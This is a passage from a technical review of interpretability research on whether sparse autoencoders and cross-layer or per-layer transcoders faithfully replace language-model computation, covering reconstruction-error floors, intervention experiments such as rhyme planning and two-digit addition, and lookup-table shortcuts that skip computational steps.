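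Older evidence also points to an error that remains however wide the SAE is. Gao and colleagues (2024) fitted the reconstruction error of SAEs of different widths with a power law plus a constant, and suggested that the constant might come from an unstructured part of the activations. According to Shi and colleagues, a test with random Gaussian data supports this explanation. For GPT-2 Small, the error scaled as width to the power −0.26, so an SAE ten times wider had about 45 percent less error. For Gaussian data, the power was −0.04, so the same increase in width reduced the error by only about 9 percent.

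Engels and colleagues found a similar constant for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With n features, the unexplained share of the variance is about

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives 31 percent for 16,384 features and 22 percent for a million. It would take about 47 million features to get within one percentage point of the 18.6 percent floor. Shi and colleagues stress that the floor is an extrapolation, and nobody has proved that a better method couldn't go below it. They also list a result for Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, where SAEs with up to 33.5 million features explained at least 65 percent of the variance. So even very large dictionaries can leave a large share of the variance unexplained, whether or not there is a floor.

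The SAEs' crude encoders seem to be a small part of the problem. Engels and colleagues kept the SAEs' features but replaced the encoders with a search that looked for a good sparse combination for each vector separately, using the same number of active features. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, and almost none of that reduction came from the remainder.

### What happens without the leftover

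Engels and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, which raised the cross-entropy loss. Adding back either the predictable part of the error or the remainder reversed a share of this increase roughly in proportion to that part's size. Neither part behaves like harmless noise, though one would expect the remainder to affect the loss if it consists of the SAE's mistakes.

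Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random vectors of the same length. Later work, which Engels and colleagues cite, found that SAE errors do not raise the loss more than vectors pointing along the difference between two real activations. So small random disturbances have fairly little effect on later layers, but SAE errors lie in directions that those layers respond to.

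Marks and colleagues tested error nodes by removing them. According to Shi and colleagues, removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit model and limited its best performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This is likely because the stream carries everything that earlier layers wrote, so whatever an SAE drops from it is lost to all later layers, whereas an error in an MLP's output affects only what that layer adds to the stream. The damage in the 50 percent test shows that a CLT's error nodes matter too, even though they stand for errors in MLP outputs and removing them should do less harm. They can also hide an entire computation, as in the scrambled request.

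The size of the error is a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe a site where the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent it. By contrast, a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues splits the activation vectors for concepts into two parts, one of which combines a few directions that strongly affect which words the model will produce. This part holds only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest. Shi and colleagues know of no replication. If such results hold more widely, an error of 20 percent could be trivial or could contain most of what matters for the answer.

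### Too few features, or a flawed method

Missing features certainly account for some of the error, because the predictable part of it shrinks as SAEs grow. Dictionaries tend to learn common features first, so the missing ones should be mostly rare. The researchers who trained the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet expected to be orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. This explanation is the most favorable to the hypothesis, since it implies that the larger network exists and that replacement models so far include too little of it.

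Part of the leftover may come from the training method. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who generated data made only of sparse features, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features on it. Two common types of SAE left about a third of the variance unexplained, and recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions when all features were equally frequent. Another type recovered 99.9 percent of them. Real activations differ from such data in many ways, but the experiment shows that a leftover of about the size seen in real models can arise even when a sparse network generated everything. A leftover this large therefore can't be evidence for a dense component unless someone first rules out the training method as its cause.

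### Dense and curved structure

A feature for a quantity that matters at nearly every token, such as the position in a sentence or the confidence of a prediction, adds to the sparsity penalty at nearly every token. The CLT's penalty is about λ per active feature, so such a feature lowers the training loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ on average. Otherwise, leaving the quantity in the error gives a lower loss.

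The CLT for the 18-layer model has about five active features per layer and token. If an MLP's output contained ten independent quantities that varied at every token, describing them would take twice that many active features, before counting any sparse ones. A larger dictionary wouldn't help, because the limit is on how many features can be active. Only a less sparse CLT could describe these quantities, and then the claim that few features are active at once would be wrong for this part of the model.

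Engels and colleagues define their dense component broadly: it could be noise, something that doesn't correspond to individual directions, or anything else that isn't sparse. Their floor is therefore compatible with interference as well as with dense computation.

Some structure is sparse but not one-dimensional. For example, models represent the days of the week and the months in circles, and Shi and colleagues describe a counting task in which the number of characters lies on a curve. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has k features spaced evenly around it, of which only the nearest is active, at the strength that minimizes the error. The average squared error is then 5 percent for 8 features, 1.3 percent for 16 and 0.3 percent for 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a curved representation makes the error fall more slowly,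 but the error still approaches zero as features are added. If two features could be active at once, four features along two perpendicular axes would reconstruct the position exactly.

Curvature is more of a problem for the idea that each unit stands for one thing. A feature in the middle of such a list stands for a slice of the circle, and the number of slices depends on the size of the dictionary. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs use many more features for curved concepts such as years than those concepts have dimensions. However, Shi and colleagues describe a construction in which compressing twelve correlated features, each with a single direction, produces a similar circle, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model lacks ordinary features.

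### Could the rest be interference?

Interference would explain some of the evidence. It would be the sum of many small, unrelated contributions, so to an SAE it would look much like Gaussian noise. It would also produce a floor like the one Gao and colleagues fitted, and it would be hard to turn into interpretable features.

The overlap between features in superposition doesn't by itself imply the floor. In m dimensions, n directions of length one always overlap by at least n(n − m)/m in total, counting the square of the overlap for each ordered pair. For the pentagon, this minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the pentagon attains it. Shi and colleagues point out that this bound limits how well a linear map can read feature values, and doesn't apply to an SAE that rebuilds activations. For someone who knows the pentagon's features, the error in rebuilding its activations has no floor.

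Loss measurements also suggest that most of the leftover is not harmless interference. If it were, replacing activations with their reconstructions should raise the model's loss only a little, but it raises the loss considerably. Some interference may still be mixed in with missing features and mistakes.

If interference makes up much of a real leftover, the errors should be largest on tokens where features with strongly overlapping directions are active together, after controlling for how many features are active and how strongly. This would be a more direct test, but none of the measurements above includes it.

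## Do interventions on the replacement predict what happens in the model?

The errors considered so far arise on ordinary text, without interventions. Read literally, the 2022 hypothesis also requires the sparse network and the original model to respond alike when a feature is changed. This is harder than matching outputs on ordinary text, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

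Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first work out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, and a replacement model that did either would match its output. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in the attribution graph. They suppressed these in the original model and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

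*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a successful prediction is evidence for the replacement because the features come from the replacement but the effect is measured in the original model. A replacement that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The check is only partly independent, however, because the effect depends on how researchers carry out the intervention.

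### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model doesn't contain the CLT's features, so researchers change its MLP outputs by the amount that a feature contributes in the replacement. In the three-feature CLT from earlier, feature A has activation 3 and writes (0, 1) to MLP output 1, so it contributes (0, 3). To switch A off at layer 1, we subtract (0, 3) from the original model's MLP output 1, which changes it from (0, 2.5) to (0, −0.5). Layer 2 then reads (3, 0) instead of (3, 3), and the original model's own layer 2 MLP runs on that input.

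With this input, feature C scores −3 and becomes inactive. The replacement predicts that the layer 2 MLP will no longer write C's (0, 3), so its output should be (3.5, 0). What A writes to layer 2 stays in place, because this change covers only layer 1. The lead of "yes" should then grow from 0.5 to 6.5. If the original's MLP still writes (3.5, 3), the lead grows only to 3.5, and the original doesn't do what C does in the replacement.

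C's new score is the dot product of C's encoder with a stream that lacks A's vector. It would be −3 whatever the original's layer 2 does, so it is not evidence for or against the replacement. Ameisen and colleagues note that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects between features for this reason. The intervention becomes informative afterward, when the change in A has to reach the output through C.

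A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues have to choose a range of layers in which to change it. Adding the feature's vectors at each layer during a run could count its effect twice, because layer 3 of the original model might already respond to the change at layer 2. Their method, constrained patching, avoids this by computing the changed MLP outputs for the whole range in advance and holding them fixed, so only the layers after the range can respond.

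The result can depend on the choice of range. If the range in the example covers both layers, the output of layer 2 becomes (3.5, 3) − (3, 0) = (0.5, 3). This still includes C's contribution, although C is now inactive, and the lead of "yes" stays at 0.5, as if A had no effect on the answer. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act on "DAG" mostly through other features in layers 13 and later, so a range that extends past those layers hides much of their effect. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges for each group of features and reported the one with the largest effect on the output.

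An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to the intervention. But it does this with the CLT, so the CLT's errors accumulate, and inside the range the method doesn't test the original model.

Both models also keep the attention patterns of the unchanged run, so they leave out any effect a feature has by changing those patterns. For example, when Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, the features for "antonym" seem to influence the answer largely through attention, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

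Researchers have to choose how strongly to change a feature. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set them to a negative multiple of their original activation. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. In the hypothesized sparse network, features are never negative, so a negative setting puts the original model into a state that the sparse network can't be in. Such an intervention may show what a direction does, but it is a poor test of whether the model and the sparse network respond alike.

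The kind of intervention can also reverse a comparison between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size by a standard faithfulness score and by how well they reproduced the model's behavior on new inputs. On one task, the circuit that did worse on new inputs got the higher score in 4.4 percent of cases when the experimenters replaced activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they replaced them with zeros.

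### Suppressing digits in 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found two main groups of paths in the graph. In one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums that end in 5. The other works on approximate size and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two groups give 95.

They then set the features for "ends in 6" to the negative of their original values. This suppressed the later features on the last-digit path but left the features for approximate size mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still 9, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself.

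By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and give 92, but Haiku's output was 91. Ameisen and colleagues say that such numerology should be treated with some skepticism.

The graph predicts that the last digit will be wrong and the tens digit will stay correct, which happened both times, but it doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear. The first result suggested that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, but the second result contradicts this. So the experiment supports the division into two paths, but it isn't evidence that the replacement can predict what the original model's last-digit path does with an unusual input.

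An intervention on a different prompt confirmed a more exact prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature for "6 plus 9" is active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and it predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected, since the sum of 9 and 9 ends in 8.

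Hanna and Ameisen tested indirect effects more systematically in the Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should choose "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The graphs contain features for "accountant" that activate features for saying "a" or "an". When a model had answered "an" correctly, setting the features for the upcoming word to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, as the graphs indicate. On prompts where the right word was "a", which these models tend to choose anyway, the interventions changed almost nothing.

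### Tests over many features

Successful case studies can't show how often a graph is right, because researchers choose the cases and the features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran broader tests.

On 20 prompts, they set each active feature to zero in turn and used the KL divergence to measure how much the original model's output probabilities changed. They compared this change with the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence on the output over all paths in the graph. Influence over all paths tracked the effects best, and activation did worst. So the longer paths in a graph add information about the original model beyond what single edges provide.

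They did the same for pairs of features, changing the earlier one from its own layer to two layers later. The graph's influence scores and the measured effects on the later feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. This statistic compares rankings, so it equals 1 if a higher influence score always goes with a larger effect, even if all the predicted sizes are wrong. The test also ignores signs, so an effect in the wrong direction can count as agreement. Some of the agreement is automatic, since a later feature that reads the stream within the changed range can respond only as its direct edges predict.

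In the most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They changed the stream at one token in both models by adding a random vector, adding a feature's encoder vector, or changing an earlier feature. At each later layer, they compared how far each model's activations had moved from their values in the unchanged run. The two models agree exactly before the change, so any difference afterward comes from how they respond to it.

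One layer later, the replacement's response and the model's had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two responses of equal length at this angle would have a normalized squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The replacement's response was therefore typically about the right size but pointed in a noticeably different direction.

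The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, with the directions drifting apart gradually and the sizes eventually becoming completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization caused the errors in size. If a change doubles the length of the stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, so its next layer receives a vector of the usual length. The local replacement still divides by the number recorded earlier, so its next layer receives a vector twice as long, and the response may lengthen the stream further.

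Larger dictionaries predicted the effects of interventions less accurately, with bigger errors in size and slightly worse directions. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, which implies that a wider CLT should learn more of the sparse network's features and so respond more like the original. Width did improve reconstruction and agreement with the original on ordinary text. If it makes responses to interventions less accurate, at least some of the added features help fit the MLP outputs without copying how the original produces them.

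The decline with width could also come from freezing normalization. It is frozen for CLTs of every size, but my guess is that this could hurt larger ones more if a change switches on more of their inactive features. Rerunning the comparison with normalization recomputed would show how much of the trend remains. It's also possible that 10 million features are far too few to see convergence, though we would then expect slow improvement with width instead of a decline.

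PLTs predicted the direction of the model's response about as accurately as CLTs did. Their normalized error was lower one layer after the intervention, but it accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLTs. So although CLTs are clearly better at matching the model's next tokens, they are not clearly better at predicting its responses to interventions.

### Rhymes planned in advance

The best-known intervention in this line of work concerns poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found planning features for "rabbit" and "habit" that are active on the newline between the two lines. They suppressed these features and activated one for "green", intervening at one token at a time. The probabilities for the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. When they injected "rabbit"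 or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

These results are hard to get by accident, because the effect appears several words after the change. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them on the same model and CLT. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin applied the same kind of intervention to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public CLTs. Without attribution graphs for these CLTs, Jacopin looked for features whose decoder vectors point toward rhyming words. The prompts were short poems that stop just before the last word. Jacopin intervened on one token at a time, at eight strengths, suppressing features for the natural rhyme and activating a feature for a different word. The table gives the highest probability the injected word reached.

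| Original model | Features in the CLT | Natural rhyme | Probability before | Highest probability after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 157 |
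| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 |

The ratios differ by more than a factor of a million, and only the first two interventions would change what the model writes. Even after a 157-fold increase, the word would appear only about once in 220,000 attempts.

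Ratios mislead here because a model turns its scores into probabilities exponentially, so the same increase in score multiplies an unlikely word's probability by more than a likely word's. Adding 5 to the score of a very unlikely word multiplies its probability by about 150. Adding 5 to the score of a word with a probability of 10 percent raises it to about 94 percent, a factor of only 9.4. Random features and directions often raised the probability of common words by factors of 10 to 200, but no random change raised a target word's probability above 0.00007. Jacopin recommends reporting the absolute probabilities and the effect on the generated text.

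Jacopin attributes the differences in size to the transcoders rather than the models. The table supports this only in part, because the CLTs for Gemma and Llama come from one source and those for Qwen from another, so the model and the CLT mostly change together. In one comparison with the same model and rhyme, Qwen3-0.6B and "-ation", the ratio is 33,860 with one CLT and 5.4 with the other. If both CLTs were good copies of the same sparse network, the corresponding interventions should have had similar effects. But the larger ratio depends on which feature is used for the injected rhyme, and it fell to 3.5 with a different one.

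The intervention worked at the last token of the prompt in six cases and at the token before it in the seventh, but never at the newline, where it worked in Haiku. Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, since a vector added there can reach the output directly. The features that Jacopin suppressed and activated were all inactive at the last token. The successful interventions therefore pushed the residual stream toward a word without testing whether the model uses those features to choose it.

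Jacopin also had the models write the whole last line while intervening on the newline before it. With Gemma and the CLT of 426,000 features, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change in the intended way. In a last test on Gemma, without a transcoder, Jacopin replaced the newline's entire activation vector at every layer with the one from a poem that was identical except for the rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change.

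This last result makes it unlikely that poor features are the only reason for the failure at the newline. The small models may not plan their rhymes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from activations, found signs of planning at the newline that grow with model size. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear effect. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and got the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time in their larger Qwen models, but those models rarely adapted the rest of the line to it.

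The stress test shows that an intervention can change the output greatly even when there is no evidence that the model uses the feature. It doesn't refute the claim about Haiku, because Haiku's planned word appeared at the end of the line, which an immediate push toward the next token wouldn't explain.

### How much agreement is enough?

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. For this purpose, it is enough that the original model changes in the predicted direction. If swapping Texas features for California features changes Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", this shows that Haiku represents Texas on the way to "Austin", even if the replacement model gets the size of every effect wrong. Predicting the right direction is also enough for someone who wants a lead to follow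 up with other methods.

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they usually change groups of features, check only the direction of the effects and use the layer with the largest effect. They write that, ideally, one could predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

The hypothesis requires something close to that ideal, at least for features that matter to the output. If the replacement and the original agree on the sign of a few effects, that shows that certain directions in the original's activations do roughly what their labels suggest. But a model could have a direction for Texas and use it to find the state's capital without simulating a larger network in which every unit stands for one thing.

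The original neurons can pass some of the same tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies with a model's own neurons in place of CLT features and got analogous results. Passing those tests therefore can't be evidence for a wider sparse network over the neurons the model already has.

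## Can a replacement match every layer and still compute differently?

When an intervention affects the replacement and the original differently, the replacement may be reaching the same result by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the two models' steps agree, and low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training text could have learned a different function, and the difference would show up only on unusual inputs.

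### Why checking every layer should help

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) also gives a reason for optimism, using sorting programs as an analogy. Given the list 2, 3, 1, one program might keep swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, which gives 2, 1, 3 and then 1, 2, 3. Another might first swap the smallest number into first place, which gives 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. Both produce the same result, but the lists in between differ. If two programs' memory has to agree after every step, they are probably the same program.

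A transcoder has to meet a similar condition, because it must match the output of every MLP with only one nonlinear step.

The argument is weaker for CLTs than for PLTs. A CLT's estimate for layer 5 can come entirely from features that read the stream at layer 1. The CLT then matches the original after every layer but computes the fifth state four layers too early. Even within a single layer, a replacement can match the output and compute it differently, as Olah shows with a toy model in a note he calls very preliminary.

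### A memorized input

Olah's original layer takes a vector x and returns the absolute value of each entry, using two neurons per entry as in the exact solution of 2022. Each entry of x is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Nothing is in superposition here, so a faithful transcoder would copy the neurons, and transcoders trained on this data easily learn to.

Olah then replaced 5 percent of the inputs with one fixed vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The original layer has no special treatment for p and uses one neuron for each of the three ones. But the transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to p as a whole and adds

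p × ReLU(s(p · x) − b)

to the output, where s and b are constants. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The features for the first three entries also rotated, so that p no longer activates them.

A simplified version with round numbers shows what the transcoder gains and loses. Let the datapoint feature be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and the rotated feature for the first entry be ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃). The second and third entries have corresponding rotated features.

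| First three entries of x | Original output | Transcoder output | Active neurons in the original | Active features in the transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.95, 0.95) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The transcoder is exactly right on p and wrong on a new combination of two of its entries. (The rotated features would also respond wrongly to some negative inputs, so a trained transcoder has to find a compromise.)

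These errors persist through training because the datapoint feature reduces the sparsity penalty. Using it instead of three separate features lowers the penalty on p from 2.28 to 0.94, the same reduction as in the earlier example of three merged duplicates. The reduction applies only when p occurs, and it grows with λ. This fits Olah's finding that the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength determines whether datapoint features form.

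Text from the internet contains many repeated passages, so the same conditions hold when researchers train transcoders on language models. Language models very likely memorize some of these passages too, in which case a datapoint feature would be correct. The transcoder's weights alone don't show whether the model memorized a passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the layer's response to small changes

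In the third row of the table, lowering the first entry from 1 to 0.9 should change only the first output, but in the transcoder it changes all three. This suggests a remedy that uses the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In the original layer's Jacobian at p, each of the first three outputs depends only on its own input, while the datapoint feature makes each of them depend equally on all three inputs.

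Olah added a term to the training loss that penalizes the difference between the two Jacobians. Comparing the full matrices would be very expensive, so he compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction v:

‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖²

Averaged over many random directions, this is proportional to the full difference. The extra term removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could get around the sparsity penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian but are barely active.

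If a model computes in superposition, a faithful replacement's Jacobian shouldn't match the original's perfectly. Suppose the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the other things those neurons do. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions.) A perfect copy of the sparse network would reproduce the large value and leave out the small ones. If the small values were half the size of the large one, the copy's Jacobian would have a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.55 with the original's. So a low score doesn't prove that a transcoder is unfaithful, and nobody knows what score a faithful one should get.

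Scores for real transcoders are well below 0.55. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports about 0.3 for a public transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely copy a single neuron of the original reach 0.3 alone, while the rest reach only about 0.05. Interference could explain a total of 0.3, but the 0.05 is harder to explain, because the features that don't copy a neuron are what would make the simulated network larger than the original. The paper tests only small changes, not interventions of ordinary size. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that this kind of agreement appears to get worse as transcoders for Anthropic's 18-layer model grow.

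### A CLT that skips a step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, study a different failure, which only CLTs can have. They set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its steps. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

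e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the expression is true. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only e is 1, so i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream. Since there is no interference, the original is already the sparse network that a replacement should recover.

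Lange and colleagues trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the two layers perfectly. The PLT's second layer learned to read e, f, g and h and was active only when the expression was true, as in the original. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used eight features in its first layer and none in its second. Four of the eight each recognized one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four recognized cases in which one of the XORs is false.

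In effect, the CLT learned a lookup table. A pure lookup table has one feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate at least one neuron. The feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 on this input and 0 on the other 15. It writes e and g to the output of layer 1 and i to the output of layer 2.

| For the input (1, −1, 1, −1) | Original | Lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- |
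| Active units at layer 1 | e and g | The feature for this exact input |
| Active units at layer 2 | i, which reads e and g | None |
| Steps from input to answer | 2 | 1 |

The lookup table has 0.75 active features per input on average, while the original has 1.25 active neurons. The sparsest network that reproduces both layers is therefore not the one that did the computation. Searching for the sparsest replacement can fail to find the hypothesized network even when, as here, that network exists and is simple.

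### Why the loss favors the shortcut

The CLT's penalty uses the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, so one feature that writes N vectors of length 1 counts as √N, compared with N for N separate features that each write one. The tanh widens this gap because additional vectors add almost nothing to the penalty once a feature is clearly active.

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), replacing the original's three active neurons with the single lookup feature lowers the loss exactly as much as merging three duplicates does, even though the lookup feature skips steps of the original's computation.

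CLTs that keep a fixed number of features active lack this penalty but have a similar bias. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the CLT ranks features by activation times joint decoder length and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A feature that writes to many layers therefore has an advantage over one that writes vectors of the same length to only a few.

The shortcut works less well when there are many combinations to look up. A faithful replacement for an AND of ten XORs needs 21 features, while a lookup table needs 1,024 just for the inputs that make the expression true. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible in a network with many more inputs than theirs. But the CLTs for language models are so large that they may have room for lookup tables on frequent patterns. Collapsed steps seem most likely on common phrases and simple facts, and least likely where a model combines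 many things in new ways.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true steps of a language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. If CLTs skip steps, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLT had similar numbers across layers. Joint training doesn't explain the difference, because they also trained the PLT's layers jointly, with a loss summed over all of them.

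*Cross-Layer TopK* provides a partial check in Qwen3-8B, a larger model with 36 layers. Its CLT activates 360 features per token, an average of ten per layer, and training determines how they are distributed across layers. Layer 16 has the most, 14.4, and is near the middle of the model, where the MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct. Layer 3 has 13.8 although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer has only 0.9. The paper attributes this to early features that write to all later layers with little extra overhead. Early layers therefore do some of the later layers' computation here too, but the active features aren't concentrated in the first layer as they are in GPT-2.

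Attribution graphs provide the second kind of evidence. For a few dozen prompts, Lange and colleagues added up the positive contributions to Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token by the layer of the contributing feature. With public PLTs, the total grew steadily through the layers. With a public CLT, almost all of the total came from the first two layers.

Part of this result may have a less worrying explanation. A CLT feature's edge to the output includes everything the feature writes to later layers, but the tally assigns the whole edge to the layer where the feature reads the stream. If a feature at layer 1 correctly merges ten copies of itself from later layers, all their contributions count toward layer 1. But merging probably can't account for nearly all of the shift, because many features depend on context that a model has to gather over several layers.

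### Two accounts of one license

The two kinds of transcoder differ most clearly on the MIT license, a short software license that appears in many files. It grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies, and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model has memorized the phrase or completes it using general knowledge of language.

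In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to give this answer. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. In this graph, the model appears to use general grammar, with a smaller contribution from memory. In the CLT graph, the "sell" features connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The verb-list features are missing, and the model appears to look up the phrase.

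The verb-list features do correspond to something in the original model. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When Lange and colleagues set them to −0.7 times their activation, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention changed the verb forms in a license they had made up, which the model can't have memorized.

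This is good evidence that the model can represent the verb form separately from the license, but weaker evidence that it uses this representation when it completes the real license. A strong push along a grammatical direction could turn "sell" into "selling" even if a lookup had supplied the word. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right and the PLT could be inventing intermediate structure.

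### When a long chain is a repetition

Ameisen and colleagues had already found a similar disagreement in their own graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT graph replaces them all with features at layer 1. Such merging helps explain why paths are shorter in CLT graphs (2.3 steps against 3.7 in the comparison mentioned earlier). In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph can't show this. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the same reinforcement happens in the original model, their CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

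But the repetition may not be a series of meaningful steps. A model may use neurons in several consecutive layers together to compute one feature, as though they belonged to a single wide layer. This is called cross-layer superposition, and a description of it should contain the feature only once. PLTs have to represent the feature as a chain across layers, and if they fail to learn one link, researchers can't trace the path back any further.

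Lange and colleagues suggest that if successive layers write in the same direction and don't depend on one another, they probably compute the same feature together. If a layer reads one direction and writes a quite different one, it performs a separate step. By this criterion, the seven Copenhagen features could be one feature, but getting from Copenhagen to Denmark is a separate step.

One can test this by removing what one layer passes to the next. In the XOR network, deleting e from the stream before layer 2 changes i from 1 to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). The lookup CLT writes i at layer 1, so it predicts no change. If two layers had each computed half of the same feature, cutting the connection between them would have little effect.

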